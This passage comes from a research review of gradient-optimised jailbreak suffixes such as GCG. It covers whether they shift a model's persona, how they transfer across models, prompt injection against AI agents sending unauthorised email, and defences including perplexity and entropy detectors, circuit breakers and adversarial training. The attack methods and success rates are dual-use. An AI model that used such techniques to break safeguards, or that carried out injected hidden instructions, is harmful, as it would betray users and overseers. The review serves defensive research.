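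Other results make a persona effect more plausible. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that Qwen2.5 14B, before any harmful fine-tuning, already has a small set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being taught. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

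A bad persona can therefore appear without any change to the model's weights. A suffix might produce one too if it moved activations far enough along these directions, but Nadaf edited the activations directly, and real tokens may not be able to have the same effect. The evidence also comes from only one model.

### How to test suffixes directly

A direct test could start with GCG suffixes that break an open model's refusals on new requests. It should include many suffixes from different random seeds, because a result from one suffix could be peculiar to it. The suffixes should be chosen for their attack success before anyone looks at their effect on persona. Arditi and colleagues generated 100 suffixes but analysed only one, because they had difficulty finding more that worked widely.

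The experimenter would then append each suffix to harmless questions about values, preferences and personal dilemmas, and compare the answers with those from several controls.

| Condition | What it helps to rule out or check |
|---|---|
| No added text | Traits the model already shows |
| Random tokens of the same length | Effects of any junk text |
| Readable, neutral text of the same length | Effects of a longer prompt |
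| GCG suffixes that failed to break refusals | Effects of the kinds of token GCG favours |
| A suffix that changes only style | A judge that mistakes form for character |
| A readable prompt describing a bad character | A test too weak to detect a real change of persona |
| No added text, refusal direction removed | Changes that come from losing refusal alone |

The verse suffix that Zhao and colleagues found for Llama 2 would suit the style condition because it changed the form of most answers without overcoming the model's refusals.

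Comparing a GCG suffix with one random suffix would not be enough to show that it changes the persona. Li, Dai and colleagues added random tokens to eight questions, using 200 variations and sampling 30 answers to each. The malice scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, had an average spread of 51.5 to 74.1 points across the variations, depending on the model. These models had already been fine-tuned into misalignment, so an ordinary model would probably vary less. Still, a GCG suffix should count as changing the persona only if its effect is unusual compared with the effects of many random strings.

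The number of questions matters too. Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that rates from such small sets depend heavily on the questions chosen. It measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and filters out effects that stay within the topic of the fine-tuning data. A suffix test could similarly discard answers that only repeat words from the suffix.

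The judge should see the question without the suffix, and should score coherence separately from character. Nadaf counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes most gibberish. People should also check a sample, because judge models score character only roughly. In Li, Dai and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.60.

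Activations could provide separate evidence if the experimenter kept the words of the answer the same. Nadaf gave the model the same answer after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. An experimenter studying suffixes could give the model the same neutral answer after a question with a GCG suffix and after the same question with a random suffix. Any difference along a trait direction could not then come from different answers. The experimenter would still have to subtract the effect of style, although Nadaf found that about 82% of the shared persona directions lay outside the corresponding style directions.

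To find out whether a change of persona is what makes the attack work, one could prevent the change and see whether the attack still succeeds. Lu and colleagues have a suitable method, which they call activation capping. If v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one and τ is the lowest value allowed along it, each activation h becomes

h_new = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

With τ = 2, capping raises an activation's component along the axis from 0.5 to 2 but leaves a component of 3 unchanged. Capping several layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing the models' scores on tests of ability.

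If capping stopped role-play attacks but not GCG suffixes, the suffixes would probably not depend on moving the model away from its default character. If capping stopped both, the result would be harder to interpret, because moving activations towards the Assistant also made some models refuse slightly more often. Repeating the experiment with the refusal direction removed would help, because any remaining drop in harmful answers could not come from restoring that direction.

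## Do these suffixes work on other models and against defences?

A suffix optimised on one model often works on closely related models but seldom on recent closed models. An attacker who has the weights can still break many small open models by optimising a suffix on them directly. Filters and extra safety training reduce the success of ordinary GCG suffixes, but most of these defences have done much worse against attackers who adapted to them.

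### The 2023 claim about closed models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco also worked on closed models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If such transfer were reliable, anyone with a small open model and some computing time could attack commercial systems.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested the claim on 13 open models. They optimised 20-token suffixes on the same groups of source models for up to 24 hours each, with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge. Their measure subtracts the harmful answers a model gives anyway:

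ΔASR = max(ASR with the suffix − ASR without it, 0)

The average ΔASR was close to zero on all six Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models. The suffixes transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. Two other attack methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, gave similarly uneven results.

These findings are consistent with the original data. When Meade and colleagues copied the 2023 set-up, including its phrase-list judge, they got similar results on the four open models that both studies covered. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The 2023 conclusion was too broad mainly because the open models it was based on were easy to attack.

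### Does the type of safety training matter?

The developers of all six resistant models had trained them for safety with RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Most of the easier targets had only been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model on answers from Llama 2 Chat to test whether the copy would become as robust as the original. The copy refused most plain harmful requests and scored as safer on average than one of the Starling models, but GCG broke it within a few steps. After 100 steps, ΔASR was at least 40 percentage points on the fine-tuned models in this comparison and still zero on Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling. One possible reason is that imitation teaches a model to refuse familiar requests, while preference training also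 makes harmful answers less likely.

The study's most controlled comparison doesn't support this account. Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO, and GCG broke both equally easily. They suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for DPO to help.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in Tulu 3, whose developers released a version from each training stage. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps.

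| Training stage | GCG | PAIR (rewriting by another model) | Handwritten templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Ten steps of GCG tested only 1,280 candidate suffixes, compared with 256,000 in a standard search. The success rates show how quickly the attacks work, and a longer search might rank the training stages differently. The rates also include harmful answers the model would have given without an attack. Still, all three attacks were least successful against the model that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so preference training can't be protective in general. The training method probably matters less than which answers the preference data reward.

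### Later evidence on transfer

Some newer attacks transfer well to older closed models. *TAO-Attack* reports that a universal suffix optimised on Vicuna had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. The suffix may transfer unusually well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT and may share some of its weaknesses.

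*SALSA* (2026) describes a generator trained on suffixes from Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. It reports that the generator's new suffixes still worked on GPT-4o, while a rival method's success depended heavily on which models had supplied its training suffixes. It attributes the transfer to a structure shared by suffixes from several model families. A generator could learn this structure even if most individual suffixes fail on other models.

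How well a suffix transfers also seems to depend on the source model. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, which is less strongly aligned, than Qwen's did on Llama. In *Snare*, the suffixes that transferred best to other architectures came from Llama 3 8B. Perhaps a suffix has to be more general to work on a resistant model. But the suffixes that Meade and colleagues optimised on resistant models didn't transfer reliably, possibly because many of them didn't work on the source model either.

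Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish data-specific prompts from model-specific ones. A data-specific prompt is natural text that tends to precede harmful text in general, and it should transfer well because different models learn from much the same data. A model-specific prompt, such as a typical GCG string, exploits one model's peculiarities. When they took attacks on Llama 3 8B and tried them on five other models, prompts written by a diffusion model transferred much better than GCG's.

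The best test on recent closed models is of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG to optimise 15 tokens on each side of a hidden instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the instruction, for example by sending an unauthorised email. They optimised the attacks on Qwen3-4B and tried those that worked, unchanged, on seven other models.

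| Model | Optimised for one task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The attacks kept much of their effectiveness within the Qwen family but lost nearly all of it on other models. The optimised tokens may not account for all of the success within the family, since a hidden instruction without them worked on about a quarter of the tasks in one of the four test environments. The low success rates on closed models are evidence about transfer, but they may not apply to suffixes that elicit harmful answers, because refusing a harmful request and ignoring a hidden instruction are different skills.

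GCG was also a weak attack here. On Qwen3-4B, random token proposals did about as well as gradient-guided ones. TAP, which has another model write the injection and needs no access to weights, succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 24% for GCG. When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP directly against GPT-5, it succeeded about 5% of the time. With four attempts per task, it succeeded at least once on up to 30% of the tasks.

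### Larger models and reasoning

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG directly on three open models, the largest of which was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They used AdvBench and coding requests written by GPT-4o, such as one for a script to delete a server's audit logs. They scored answers by checking them against a list of refusal phrases and by having GPT-4o judge their meaning.

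| Model | AdvBench, phrase list | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding, phrase list | Coding, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0% | – | 12.3% |

Checking responses against a list of refusal phrases overstated the attack's success by 17 to 31 percentage points on the two small models. The method was useless on GPT-OSS-20B, whose reasoning text rarely contains those phrases.

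Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack, but the three models they compare also differ in developer, training and use of reasoning. Their searches were also short, at 200 steps of 100 candidates, or about 8% of the standard number of candidates tested. A search long enough for a model with 0.5 billion parameters may be far too short for one with 20 billion.

Ehghaghi and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, with three sizes of Qwen2.5. Ten GCG steps succeeded on 99% of requests to the 0.5B model, 81% to the 3B model and 73% to the 7B model. Reaching a 50% success rate took 20 times as much computation on the 7B model as on the 0.5B one, mostly because the larger model takes about 14 times as much computation to run. Handwritten templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the 7B model, so size gave little protection against attacks that need little computation.

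A suffix may also make a bigger model agree to a harmful request without fulfilling it. Orgad and colleagues optimised universal suffixes on the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. The models agreed to the requests but then wrote about Marvel characters or fitness instead. Their average harmfulness scores were 0.05 and 0.03 out of 1, compared with 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. This is a known weakness of optimising for a fixed opening phrase, so the results don't show that a better objective would also fail.

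The coding results have at least two possible explanations. Tan and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B checks in its reasoning whether an answer would be harmful, and that harm is harder to recognise in code. The coding requests may also be less clearly harmful, since administrators have ordinary reasons to delete logs. Comparing harmful coding requests with harmless ones that need similar code would help distinguish these explanations.

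Even new small open models are still vulnerable, as Li and colleagues showed with Qwen3.5-4B. For closed models, developers' own tests often measure other kinds of attack. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report published with the model) gives success rates for campaigns of 200 attempts by an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. Such campaigns can be a harder test than a transferred suffix, but they don't measure how often gradient-guided suffixes succeed.

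Poor transfer doesn't protect a closed system from attackers who can optimise against it directly, as Boundary Point Jailbreaking did with Claude's classifiers.

### Filtering or rewriting the prompt

The simplest defence checks whether the prompt looks like ordinary text. For a prompt with tokens x_1, …, x_T, perplexity is

PP = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are to a language model. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. GCG's junk tokens are much less probable than that, so a filter can block prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. A long request can dilute the effect of a short suffix, so a windowed filter measures perplexity over a few tokens at a time and uses the highest result. Jain and colleagues examined both kinds of filter in 2023. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to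 Agentic Action* (2026), reports a detection rate of about 90% for GCG-style suffixes, but notes that perplexity filters can't catch jailbreaks written by people.

Jain and colleagues also considered paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites the user's message before the chat model reads it. The rewrite should keep the request but lose the exact tokens a suffix depends on. Paraphrasing requires an extra model call and sometimes distorts the request. It is less effective when the attack works through its meaning, as the optimised persona prompts mostly did.

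A related defence makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. The survey reports that this lowered attack success rates below 1% on five model families.

Perplexity filters are less effective against searches such as AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, which penalise improbable tokens while optimising the attack, so their prompts read more fluently. A filter strict enough to catch these prompts would also block many legitimate messages, especially those in less common languages or with technical vocabulary.

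### Detecting a sustained change in entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting change partway through the prompt. At each token, their detector computes the entropy H_t of the model's prediction for the next token. It compares this with the entropies in the fixed system prompt, using their median m and a robust measure of their spread, σ:

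z_t = (H_t − m) / σ

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The total W starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. The constant k, which is zero in the main experiments, keeps small rises from adding to W. Suppose h is 3. In an ordinary message, z might be 0.5, −0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, so W goes to 0.5, 0, 0.4 and 0. In a suffix, z might be 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9. None of these values is remarkable alone, but W reaches 3.1 at the third token and triggers the alarm.

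The main benchmark has 1,012 attacks from five methods and 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen so that overall perplexity cannot separate the two groups. The detector matched or beat the best windowed filter on all six models. It also located attacks well, with 80% of its alarms on Llama 2 7B falling inside a suffix and the rest on harmless prompts.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues report detection and false-alarm rates on a separate set of 724 attacks, also for Llama 2 7B. They varied the perplexity of the harmless prompts and reset the thresholds each time.

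| Perplexity of harmless prompts | Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the fluent attacks | Entropy | 84% | 29% |
| Similar to the fluent attacks | Windowed perplexity | 82% | 37% |
| Three times as high | Entropy | 84% | 18% |
| Three times as high | Windowed perplexity | 100% | 99% |

Even an 18% false-alarm rate is too high for blocking messages outright. If 42 of every 1,000 prompts were attacks, about the share in the researchers' simulation of real traffic, the detector would catch 35 of them and flag 172 harmless prompts, so about one alarm in six would be real. The detector is more useful for deciding which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier. In the simulation, this reduced calls to Llama Guard by 34% to 42% but caught slightly fewer attacks.

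The advantage comes mostly from adding up the evidence over many tokens. Accumulating each token's improbability in the same way worked better than accumulating entropy, with an F1 score of 0.87 against 0.82. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real.)

When the researchers tested the detector on a type of attack they had left out while setting the threshold, F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49. The fall may come mostly from the mix of prompts rather than from worse detection of new attacks, because each test had at most 312 attacks, presumably against all 1,012 harmless prompts. With 200 attacks, a detector that still caught 84% of attacks with 29% false alarms would have an F1 of only about 0.5. The researchers did not optimise a suffix against this detector, which is a more serious gap, although they acknowledge that an attacker might try to keep the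 change in entropy small.

### Training the model to resist

Other defences change the model. Circuit breakers disrupt its activations on harmful text but keep those on ordinary text nearly the same, so a harmful answer should break down as the model writes it, even if a suffix has stopped the model from refusing.

Recovery training teaches a model to refuse even after it has begun to comply. Each training example starts with a harmful request and the first words of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is", then switches to a refusal. Beyer and colleagues tested a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 trained this way and found it well protected against single attempts but not against repeated sampling.

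Adversarial training searches for attacks during training and teaches the model to refuse them. Running GCG for every example would be slow, so many methods shift the token embeddings by a free vector δ instead. In the version that Hu and colleagues use, the attacker's step raises the following quantity by changing δ, and the model's step lowers it by changing the weights:

log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)

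Training a model against suffixes made of free vectors can also help it resist suffixes made of real tokens. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), extending this kind of defence from one suffix position to twenty lowered GCG's attack success rate from 61% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts. The defence worked badly when placed in the last layers, perhaps because the suffix had already had most of its effect in earlier ones.

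Hu and colleagues argue that this training covers small changes to each training prompt but too few kinds of prompt. A model can resist an optimised string and still answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. They therefore have a diffusion model write 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keep the 16 most effective and train the target model against shifts in their embeddings. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods across several kinds of attack.

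### When a defence meets a different attack

A low attack success rate (ASR) for ordinary GCG may only mean that the defence blocks one objective. Circuit breakers, for example, stopped nearly all GCG attacks that used the default phrase, but far fewer that used the REINFORCE objective. The survey reports an ASR of about 3.8% against circuit breakers on HarmBench, and about 54% for Crescendo, which leads the model towards the harmful request over several turns.

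Safety training can make a model more resistant to one attack but more vulnerable to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra reinforcement learning for safety. With the extra training, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%, which testing with PAIR alone would have missed.

In a fair test, the attacker knows about the defence and optimises against it. The survey reports that when Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences this way, most failed, with ASRs above 90%. If the defence is a detector, the attacker includes its score in the search objective. If the model itself has been trained to resist attacks, the attacker runs new searches on the defended weights, because old suffixes can fail even when the defence is weak. *Snare* reports almost no transfer in either direction between a model and its lightly fine-tuned,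 defended version, so testing only with suffixes from the original would make the defence look nearly perfect.

A fair test of a defence also requires an attack that works properly on the undefended model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) notes that published GCG success rates for Llama 2 7B on AdvBench range from 23.7% to 88%. If a defence appears to cut GCG's success to 20%, a poor implementation of GCG could account for most of the drop. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists other common problems, including faulty software, sampling only the most likely answer, comparing single attempts with repeated ones, and ignoring how often a defended model refuses harmless requests.

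Combining defences helps, though it raises the cost of every request. The survey describes a combination of input clean-up, safety training, activation steering and an output classifier that lowered the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%. It warns that the remaining risk rises substantially when attackers adapt and coordinate.
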